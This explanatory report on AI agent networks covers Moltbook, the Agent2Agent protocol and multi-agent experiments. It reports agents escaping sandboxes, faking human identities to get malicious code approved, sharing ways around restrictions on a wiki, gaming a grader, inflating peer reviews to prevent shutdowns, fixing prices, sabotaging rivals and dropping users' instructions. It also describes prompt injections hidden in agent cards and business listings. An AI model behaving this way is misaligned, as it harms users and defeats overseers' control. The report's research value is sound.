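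Newport explains in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that a language model produces plausible text, and a plausible plan is not always an acceptable one. A junior engineer whose boss asks for a break-in to a test server knows that stealing the answers would defeat the purpose. A model may propose stealing them because that resembles clever solutions in its training text, and the harness then carries out the plan. Newport compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog in the hope of a tidier garden. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, the cause is the owner's negligence rather than a dog gone rogue.

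This is a good argument about blame. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, the Associated Press has similarly advised reporters to explain what a system does, who built it and whom it could affect. The argument is much weaker when applied to danger, because describing a system more accurately doesn't make it safer. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that models extend whatever plot their context has begun and cannot step back to assess whether it has become absurd, but they too think the risk is real.

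The phrase "what the set-up allowed" also does not fit every case. Higgins relies on a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was reviewing its agents' internet access during training and evaluation. That remark does not establish that no restrictions existed. Moody himself describes agents "evading containment" in their sandboxes. A flawed sandbox allows an escape only in the sense that it fails to prevent one, since its builders plainly meant to forbid it.

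Moody takes the incidents seriously. He counts three major ones, including a British government test in which an agent invented human identities to get malicious code approved, and his headline mentions researchers' growing calls for a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes one of those researchers, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. Moody also describes how agents at Hugging Face pressed one another to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and concedes that it is hard to see what other words could describe this behaviour.

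Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, takes that concession much further. Someone who expects agents to behave roughly like people, he argues, would have predicted the sacrifices, the division into planners and workers, and the arguments, while someone who sees them as mere programs needs a new explanation for each. He does not claim that the agents have feelings. People say that Amazon "wants" something because it helps them guess what Amazon will do, not because they believe a company has desires. Both sides can be right, since a word may help predict what an agent does and still be a bad way to decide who pays for the damage.

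### What watching them teaches

Moltbook is more useful for research than its jokes suggest. In 2021 Facebook built WW, a copy of its social network full of bots with different personas, to model how users might react to changes in its recommendations. Such a closed simulation contains only the behaviour its designers thought to include, whereas Moltbook was open to strangers with their own motives. Within days, an agent called Shellraiser had a cryptocurrency in its honour and 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents on the site. Cohney calls the site a "speed-run" of the history of social media, and noticed that agents left alone for long enough drift towards cosmic themes.

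Alexander also makes a strong argument for leaving such sites open, based on timing. If agents are going to behave strangely in groups, he would like people to see it while the agents are still "silly lobster-Redditors" that someone can easily shut down. A ban in February 2026 would have delayed the discovery until the agents were more capable.

The other sceptical claims weaken the case that Moltbook was useful for research. If marketers and pranksters wrote the most striking posts, those posts are evidence about them rather than about agents, and if careful users approved everything their agents wrote, the site showed little about unsupervised agents. Researchers would need the prompts and command logs behind the posts to study agents through Moltbook, but the public feed contained neither. A planned trial can record both, and *Agents of Chaos*, a three-week live study in February, found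 security and privacy weaknesses in realistic conditions.

An experiment can also be useful for research even if nobody contained its risks. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compares that summer's incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and a virus may be well worth studying even if the laboratory fails to contain it. The people harmed are often not the ones who learn something. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* criticises operators who release agents as a "social experiment" on Wikipedia and volunteer software projects that have asked them not to. The developer whom MJ Rathbun attacked had not agreed to be part of an experiment either.

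### What would prove the sceptics wrong

A few Moltbook agents had provisionally scheduled a strike for 1 March, during which they would switch to open-source models for 24 hours. Alexander doubted that agents with a four-hour limit could organise anything a month ahead, but said that even a small strike would move him towards calling the site real. More generally, the imitation claim fails if an agent's work for its operator changes because of something another agent posted. The claim about prompting fails if, in complete logs, agents with bland instructions arrive at a harmful joint plan without anyone editing their output.

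Moltbook has produced little of this kind, but the attack on Hugging Face produced a good deal, because the agents acted on one another's messages and affected another company's servers. A sceptic can fairly answer that people set the task, supplied the tools and failed to watch the agents. But nobody had prompted the agents to work together, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

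## The case for building agents that coordinate

Advocates of coordination think developers should plan for agents to work together instead of trying to keep them apart. They argue that if agents are going to exchange messages anyway, people should choose what the agents work on and be able to read their messages. They also expect a team of agents to do work that a single agent cannot. Researchers have begun comparing teams with single agents, and the results range from an 81% improvement to a 70% loss.

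### What advocates hope to gain

The economic argument for coordination is that it lets agents divide labour. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a hypothetical agent that answers a user's question with help from a second agent, which has relied on a third. If the agents pass payment back along the chain according to how useful each contribution was, each has a reason to specialise in what it does best.

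Advocates also want agents to check one another's work, because a second agent may catch a mistake that the first would repeat. But the checker may be biased. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven leading models and found that an agent may inflate its review of another if it thinks a poor review could get that agent shut down.

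Agents could also negotiate deals that few of their users would bother to negotiate themselves. Suppose two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same dates, and one of them minds less about going elsewhere. Their agents could discover this and agree on compensation for that person, who could spend it on something that matters more to them.

The argument most relevant to safety is that if developers give agents an approved channel, they at least know where to look for coordination, while agents without one sometimes make their own. In June 2026, according to Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 472*, OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read the web found a way to write to an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions. Businesses want common standards because without them, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new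 home* (2026) describes, a company has to build each connection between different makers' agents itself.

### One exchange under Agent2Agent

Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that maintains shared software. By April 2026 more than 150 organisations supported it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). In August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation's body for agent software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists supply chains, financial services and mobile devices among its uses.

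Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of a planning agent that needs a driving route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport without tolls, and asks another company's agent for one. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The planning agent downloads the route agent's card, a file at a fixed address on the other company's website. The card describes the agent's skills, with examples, and explains where to send requests and how to authenticate.
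2. The planning agent sends its request with a credential, such as an access token. Anyone can read the card, but the address that accepts requests is normally open only to callers with a valid credential.
3. The route agent opens a task, gives it an identification number and marks it as submitted, then as working.
4. If the route agent needs more information, such as a departure time, it pauses the task and sends a message asking for it. It can also pause to ask for permission, and the planning agent can pass that request up to a person.
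5. The route agent returns the finished route and marks the task as completed. It can also mark a task as failed, cancelled or rejected.

The planning agent sees the card, the messages, the task's state and the result, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. Companies can therefore connect their agents without revealing how those agents work, but this also limits how much the protocol can make visible.

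The protocol also doesn't guarantee honest intent. A company can digitally sign its card, which lets the planning agent confirm that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. But a fraudster can sign a card too. Ghumare describes one attack that copies a trusted company's card and changes only the address for requests, and another that hides a prompt injection in the card's description. Checking signatures helps against the copied card, but not against hidden instructions in a card that a dishonest company signed itself.

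The protocol does not produce a complete record either. Task numbers help people trace a request, but if the route agent calls other tools, each layer keeps its own log. There is also no standard directory of agents. Anyone who wants to oversee a whole network has to add a complete record, a directory, and a way to establish who is behind each agent.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest.

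OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company had agents work on all the open Millennium problems, using a new model more capable than any it had released. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the web and send messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down.

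Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result. Its staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

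The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) while solving the problem. They averaged one message per 48,000 tokens, so most of their effort went into work between messages. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison estimated the cost of the whole effort using the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, 130 billion tokens would come to about $6.5 million.

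The proof is the best evidence that a very large group of agents can do sustained, useful work. It is harder to tell how much the coordination contributed, because OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a run that used the same model and budget but no messages between agents. A model that strong might have succeeded through many separate attempts. The agents also worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

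### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

Google DeepMind gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematics problems and told them not to cheat. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library that displayed every successful proof. According to Clark, they solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found that it could fool the automatic grader by redefining the notation in a problem. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the remaining 34 past the grader.

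Nine agents cheated without hesitation, and five more joined them after holding back at first. Some of these five had seen false proofs pass and decided that the warning against cheating was a bluff. Others had lost problems they were working on, because a problem disappeared from the pool as soon as any agent submitted an accepted proof. Another 62 agents never noticed, and the other 24 refused to cheat and raised the alarm. These 24 filed reports, posted on the message board and proposed fixes, and one stopped work in protest.

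The objectors outnumbered the cheats 24 to 14, but they could not remove a false proof or formally dispute one. Nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints. DeepMind's researchers see the objections as a promising start towards self-government, and they recommend open channels that people can audit, with graduated penalties for agents that break the rules.

The record left by the agents supports part of that recommendation, since the researchers used it to reconstruct what happened. But the agents also spread the trick through the shared library. If they had worked separately, the one that found the flaw might have been the only one to use it. A readable channel helps people intervene in time only if someone is watching it and has the power to act.

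### Does a team do better than one agent?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers together. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams discussed the problem, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and discussion between agents. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, and gave single agents and teams the same amount of computing.

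| Task | One agent's success rate | Relative change with the best team | Relative change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The financial tasks suited teams because one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. To make an object in Minecraft, a single agent could look up the recipe, place the materials and craft it in three turns. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent. It then used much of its budget on messages.

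Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict when more agents help. If *p* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*p*. This falls to zero at *p* = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. Above that, there is less room for improvement, and the overhead of coordinating outweighs the gain. But the 0.040 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be far from 45%. The table also has exceptions to this pattern. Teams gained a little on office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and hardly anything on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34% of the time.

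The paper also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra computing work that results from coordination failures. Teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, so the error figures support the case for agents checking one another less strongly than they seem to.

In October 2026 the 45% rule failed a test in customer service. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared one agent with a team of three in about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In the team, a coordinator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed the paper's basic checks and tied in the other.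 In the main analysis its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. Without a spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The main reason for having a policy adviser was to reduce wrongful changes to the database, but it did not measurably do so.

Some of that loss probably came from a badly built team. The coordinator could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it did exactly what the order said only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi acknowledge that this did not meet a standard they had set in advance. They also used mostly small, cheap models, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

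Searching for security flaws suited a team much better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a group of 45 agents with a shared forum that found 266 flaws in 15 open-source projects, using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. The group found about ten flaws per million tokens and the separate agents about three, but Anthropic had confined the separate agents to each project's core code. Within that code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so it may be worth using both.

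Teams of agents did badly when they had to pool what they knew. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, in which the facts they all had favored the wrong choice and the decisive facts were known only to individual members. Groups running on its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

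### Agents that trade for people

Businesses often offer things their websites don't list, so customers have to phone to find out. An agent can ask with very little effort. To test whether this would benefit customers, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents represented up to 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses.

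They calculated a customer's benefit as *V* × *F* − *P*, where *V* is the value of getting what the customer wanted, *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. They set *V* at twice the average price. If the average meal costs $11, a customer who pays that price for the right meal gains $11, but one who pays the same and doesn't get the outdoor seating they wanted loses $11.

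When the search system showed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. With ordinary search, the leading models still did better than someone who picked the cheapest business with the right menu without checking anything else.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices. Some agents, including those running on GPT-4o, were easy to manipulate, and instructions hidden in a business's description could divert all their payments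 to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all such manipulation, so this weakness may fade as models improve, but the preference for first offers affected both strong and weak models.

Sellers' agents that bargain well can hurt customers. Anthropic put three to eight selling agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. This is a problem for advocates who rely on open channels, because the agents colluded using information anyone could read.

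Agents may also concede things their users never agreed to give up. In another Anthropic experiment, three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Agents on every model sabotaged one another's work, in some cases with scripts that repeatedly shut down a rival's programs. Groups running on Mythos 5 eventually reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs. In several of those runs, the agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. A truce is better than sabotage, but the users might have wanted to be consulted first.

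### A market with barriers

Tomašev and colleagues propose barriers to keep trouble among agents from spreading to everyone else. A "sandbox economy" is their term for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade, and "permeability" is how easily events inside and outside it affect each other. If nobody intervenes, they expect a huge, unplanned market with few barriers to develop. Something like the 2010 flash crash could then spread from agents' trades to people's savings.

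One possible barrier is a separate currency. Agents would use it to pay one another, and people or regulators would control its exchange for ordinary money. If prices in the agent market collapsed overnight, they could pause the exchange to give themselves time to respond before the losses reached anyone's bank account. But a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to buy real things for people, and the barrier protects less as more trade crosses it. No single company can maintain the barrier, because how much trade crosses it depends on what everyone does. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots already buy things through users' ordinary accounts.

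A separate currency could also make bargaining fairer. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money. Each user's agent would get an equal budget to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The result would count as fair if no user preferred another's share, including any unspent money. They acknowledge that a more capable agent could still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part. Their paper proposes the currency and the auction but does not test either.

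### Where the three views part

Sceptics, advocates and people who warn about agent networks disagree about how much agents act on their own. Sceptics trace the behaviour back to people's prompts. The warning requires only that agents take harmful steps that no person chose. The advocates' case depends on agents choosing some steps themselves, because an agent that needs a prompt for each step saves little work.

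People also disagree about whether a message from one agent leads another to do harm or only to write more text. This question is difficult for advocates of coordination because an agent is useful to a team only if it acts on what other agents send, and acting on those messages also makes it vulnerable to planted instructions.

If agents coordinate without being asked to, as they appear to have done at Hugging Face, leaving out a shared channel is weak protection. Developers have more control over when coordination happens if it has to be built. Anthropic concluded that good coordination does not follow automatically from greater intelligence or from making each agent safe, although its selling agents fixed prices without being encouraged to. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects developers to struggle to find the right balance in getting agents to cooperate.

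Sceptics of the risks and advocates of coordinating agents both rely on sandboxes. Sceptics cite them as a reason not to worry, and advocates want to use them to run large groups of agents safely. Those who warn of the risks doubt that sandboxes will contain capable agents that share what they learn.

The remaining dispute is whether people can supervise a large group of agents at all. Sceptics of the warning say that operators can shut down their own agents, while people who give the warning answer that no one can stop everyone's agents at once. Advocates of agents that coordinate want people to supervise them through the channels the agents use. In the Navier–Stokes run, that would have meant reading more than eight messages a second for 88 hours, or trusting another AI system to read them.

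## Did the agents on Moltbook act on their own and together?

Moltbook is the largest public record of agents writing to one another, and researchers have collected more than a million of its posts. Some agents seem to have posted on a timer, with nobody prompting each post, but there is little evidence that the agents organised anything among themselves. Much of what looked like joint action can be explained more simply by one operator running many accounts or by instructions that the site gave to every agent.

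### An open database and 17,000 owners

Matt Schlicht, Moltbook's founder, said he had left all of its coding to AI. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Wiz researchers browsing the site as ordinary users found a database key within minutes in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Such a key is normally harmless because the database has rules that limit what its holder can see. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read and alter everything in it.

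The database listed 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 owners, or 88 agents per owner. Nothing limited how fast someone could register agents, so one person could have created a million with a short program. The site also had no way to check that a poster was an AI. A person could send text straight to Moltbook's server, and it would appear as an agent's post.

The ratio of 88 to 1 counts all registered agents, including many that never posted. A picture of the site's front page in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows 2.8 million agents and 1.5 million posts, so more than a million agents cannot have posted. The number of owners is also uncertain. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University counted 18,651 Twitter accounts that owned agents. Almost a third had no followers, so some may have been spare accounts belonging to the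 same people.

For research, the open database is a bigger problem than the number of owners. It held the login token each agent used to post. Wiz reported the flaw on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook blocked outsiders from changing posts at 00:44 UTC on 1 February. Before then, anyone who found the database key could post as any agent, rewrite old posts or interfere with the votes.

Every study of Moltbook's posts relies on the site's own record of who wrote what. If someone had altered that record, the researchers' copies would look normal. Nobody has shown tampering on a large scale, and most posts in the longer datasets date from after Moltbook closed the database. But by Ning Li's dating, the famous first posts about consciousness, the lobster-themed religion and the end of humanity appeared before then, between 28 and 30 January. Even after the repair, a person could use an agent's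 key to post by hand, so the record shows which account posted but not whether an AI wrote the text.

### Telling people from timers

Ning Li tried to separate automatic posting from human prompting by looking only at timing. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever it suits them. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.2. Gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours also average four hours but give a ratio of about 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

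The revised paper, dated 12 February, covers 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 agents had the five posts that the calculation required, so the other 82% could not be classified. Of the 9,838, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as something in between.

A fully automatic agent can easily score above the cut-off for autonomy, because a heartbeat makes it visit the site but does not make it post. If it posts on a random quarter of its visits, its ratio is √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three visits in four. A change of schedule would also make it look irregular. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version of Moltbook's instructions that told agents to return every 30 minutes, whereas Ning Li assumed at least four hours.

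Regular timing also doesn't prove that an agent chose what to write, because a person can compose a message and have a script publish it every hour. In one group of posts that Ning Li examined, which were about minting a cryptocurrency token, 64% came from accounts with regular timing.

### The shutdown as a test

Moltbook went offline after the breach. When it came back on 3 February, operators had to set up a new login for every agent. Ning Li treats this as a natural experiment, an accident that separates two groups much as a researcher would. Agents whose operators were paying attention should have come back before unattended ones. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

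The idea is clever, but the comparison has several faults. The 36.9% seems to be left over from the paper's first version, dated 7 February, which put human-influenced accounts at 36.8%. The revised figure is 54.8%, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. The revised paper also reports that 47.9% of accounts active from 3 to 6 February were autonomous, and attributes this to automatic agents needing no new login and so returning before people did. An early rush of irregular accounts could have given way to regular ones within three days. But the two explanations contradict each other about which agents needed a person's help, which the whole test depends on.

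The shutdown's dates are also in doubt. The paper gives its length as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the methods section are 68 hours apart. A start on 1 February instead of 31 January would make the times match the 44-hour figure, but it would not explain why Li and colleagues, the separate team that found agents barely adapted to one another, recorded almost 164,000 comments and replies on 2 February, when the site was supposedly down.

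The shutdown may have distorted the main result. An agent that posts every four hours, with 20 such gaps and one 44-hour gap while the site is offline, has a ratio of about 1.4, so it counts as human-influenced even though nobody prompted its posts. Ning Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the outage. In two four-day periods after the restart, the share of autonomous accounts was 47.9% and then 39.3%, compared with 15.3% for the full 14 days. Agents tend to look steadier over short periods, so the outage probably explains only part of the difference.

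The results also changed a great deal between versions. The first version classified 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and found that irregular accounts were more likely to have owners without Twitter followers and to post promotional material. Five days later, with more data and a stricter method, neither association was statistically significant. Ning Li acknowledges this and concludes that the classification now depends mainly on the shutdown, which is the weakest part of the study.

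The paper's best-known finding is that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. Ning Li searched for the earliest post on each of six themes. Three of the first posters had irregular timing, one fell in the middle range, and the other two could not be classified by their timing. But if only 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random will include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51), so the finding is weak evidence that people started these themes.

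The change in themes after the shutdown is a little more informative. Anti-human material fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it. A few operators may have been responsible for it and not logged in again, or the novelty may have worn off. Another theme, agents' talk of "my human", came from Moltbook's own skill file, which contained a suggestion that agents share something they had helped their human with. People probably started much of the famous material, as investigations of viral screenshots had already indicated, but 54.8% is not a reliable estimate of how much of Moltbook they were responsible for.

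### What other studies measured

Other researchers examined how the accounts interacted, regardless of who was behind them. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public datasets to follow agents through the site's first month. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covered its first nine days. Several of the studies report reciprocity, the share of links between agents in which each has commented on the other's posts.

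| Study | Sample | What it examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 290,251 posts, up to 8 February | Whether agents' posts changed after votes or after commenting | No more change than chance would produce |
| Feng and colleagues | 148,335 agents, one month | Shared patterns of posting, complaints, replies | Clear patterns in 68.8% of larger communities, but 2.9% reciprocity |
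| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1.3 million posts, 40 days | Replies, votes, effects of new instructions | 3.3% reciprocity; agents followed changes in the instructions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 27,269 agents, nine days | Replies, signs of shared control | 4.1% reciprocity; 13.7% of agents showed a sign of shared control |

Reciprocity is usually between 20% and 60% on sites for people, but Ning Li found only 1.1% on Moltbook. That figure may be too low, because the study had complete threads for just 11.6% of comments and so would have missed many of the comments that agents returned. The studies also support one another less than they appear to in the table, because the data Feng and colleagues combined include the archive Zhang and colleagues used.

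Still, other measures suggest that agents seldom held conversations. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of agents that started a thread never returned to it, and that 64.6% of comments neither supported nor disputed the post above them. Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Thirty got no comments, and only one drew recommendations of real accounts or posts.

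The speed of replies gave a misleading impression of conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical first comment came 16 seconds after a post. Replies can come that quickly even if each agent visits only occasionally. If 10,000 agents each visit once every four hours at different times, one arrives every 1.4 seconds on average.

In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), Holtz asks whether posting on the site was social or only "an as-if performance". According to the summary of the results in *The Moltbook Files* (2026), the network had the broad shape of a human one, with a few very active accounts and short chains connecting most agents, but replies were shallow and many posts were near-copies. Holtz leaves open whether this was a thin imitation of human exchange or social behaviour that looks different from ours.

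### Why some studies find norms

The studies that found a society on Moltbook mostly measured different things from those that found none. Feng and colleagues looked for norms by sorting each community's posts into groups with similar meaning. They then used a language model to classify whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear convention. By this test, 130 of the 189 larger communities had at least one norm.

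But agents can write similar posts without learning from one another. If a thousand copies of one model read the same instructions and then write in a gardening forum, their posts will be similar even if no copy reads what the others wrote. And some of the conventions were just token-minting messages, fixed blocks of code that any script could publish.

Those messages made up 57.2% of all posts in the dataset. On 9 February alone there were 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. Li and colleagues stopped collecting data on 8 February and removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times, so the two teams studied very different data.

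How connected the agents appear also depends on how the network is defined. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) analyses one network that links agents who take part in the same discussions and another that records who commented on whom. If 100 agents comment on a post without answering one another, the first network has 4,950 links among the commenters, while the second has only their 100 links to the author.

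Complaints about the minting are better evidence of a norm, because an agent has to notice what others are posting before it can object. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the minting in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints. In one, an agent objected that every other post was spam, with "zero actual conversations". But the study does not show that any complaint led another agent to stop minting.

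The two teams also disagree about whether agents respond to popularity. Feng and colleagues compared agents' posts with their self-descriptions and found that 71% of agents strayed further from the description after their most popular post. However, posts were already drifting from the descriptions during agents' first week, so this might have happened without the votes. Li and colleagues checked for that by shuffling the votes at random, and found that real votes predicted agents' later posts no better than shuffled ones. Their test is more convincing, but because it tracks the content of many posts, it would miss an agent that obeyed a hidden instruction once and then went back to its usual subjects.

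Moltbook itself had the clearest influence on agents' behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes in 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and compared them with what agents did next. New limits on posting worked immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist that agents ran at each visit. A redesign of that checklist in March halved the number of daily posts. Thousands of agents changed their behaviour at the same time without consulting one another, because they were following the same instructions. This supports the concern Willison raised in January about whoever controls those instructions.

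### One operator with many accounts

Agents coordinate when a message from one changes what another does. A person who runs many accounts can make them appear to coordinate even if they exchange no messages. The best example is four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of all the comments Ning Li had collected by then. They posted almost all of them on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Ning Li concludes that one person controlled all four, but also reports that their comments were more varied than those of other accounts, which could mean there were several operators.

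The same accounts had a large effect on the results of another study. Zhang and colleagues found that posts containing attacks scored six times as high as normal posts, and concluded that the site's ranking system rewarded them. Three of the four highest-scoring posts, which urged agents to break free of human control, came from accounts in this group. Each had between 585,000 and 731,000 points, though the study counted 27,269 agents on the site. Meanwhile, another post had included working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. The high scores may therefore have come from a script rather than from agents who supported rebellion.

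Zhang and colleagues also searched the whole site for agents under shared control. They flagged 3,734 agents, or 13.7%, that showed at least one of four signs: posting the same text as another agent, being active in the same ten-minute periods as another agent, having a name from a numbered series, or replying to their own posts. Some of these are hard to explain innocently, such as 141 accounts named "coalition_node" plus a number. But people reply to their own posts on every forum, and 1,183 agents showed that sign. Without it, the share could be as low as 9.4%. The paper calls the signs "consistent with" control by one owner, while the team's web page states as fact that single operators controlled all 3,734.

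The wave of token minting is the closest Moltbook came to coordinated disorder. One minting message did no harm, but hundreds of thousands buried everything else and spread into 47 of the 160 communities that Feng and colleagues classed as unrelated to such tokens. It is hard to say who coordinated the wave. Zhang and colleagues found one identical minting message 2,411 times under 136 names. One person with 136 accounts could have posted them all. But the scheme used a fixed format, so 136 people who each told an agent to join would have produced the same text, and so would agents that copied the idea from one another.

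### What would settle the question

Posts alone are not enough to tell these possibilities apart. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during American and European working hours, and took this as a sign that people were directing most agents in real time. But OpenClaw runs on its operator's own computer, so an agent acting on its own would also stop posting when the operator closed the laptop for the night.

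In the same study, 4.9% of responses to attack posts appeared to comply, 7.5% gave warnings or reported the post, and 17% treated the attack as an interesting philosophical question. These figures don't show how many agents obeyed, because an agent can write that it has deleted its files without deleting any, or follow the instruction without replying.

With the prompts and command logs missing from the public feed, researchers could in many cases tell whether a post or the operator prompted an agent's action, if they also knew what the agent had read and when. Suppose an agent reads a post at 14:03 that recommends a new way to back up files, and makes such a backup at 14:04. The post was probably the cause if the operator's last message was about dinner reservations, but probably not if the operator had asked for a backup at 14:00.

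Meta, which now owns Moltbook, might be able to tell from its server logs whether many accounts shared one internet address, and which posts each agent had downloaded before it acted. Meta could also run an experiment in which Moltbook shows a harmless suggestion to a random half of visiting agents, and volunteers among the operators check whether those agents act on it more often than the rest. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a similar experiment on a site for people, a 2013 study by Muchnik and colleagues, in which giving a post a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

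A negative result would still apply only to places like Moltbook. The site gave agents no common task and no reward for returning to a conversation, so they had little reason to cooperate. Agents that need one another's results to finish a job might behave differently.

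## Can a message from one agent make another agent do harm?

One agent can harm another without the two cooperating. A single message is enough if the second agent reads a stranger's post and follows the instructions in it. Moltbook's public posts show what agents wrote but not what they did next, so researchers have tested this by sending agents requests and watching what they do.

### Why orders and information look alike

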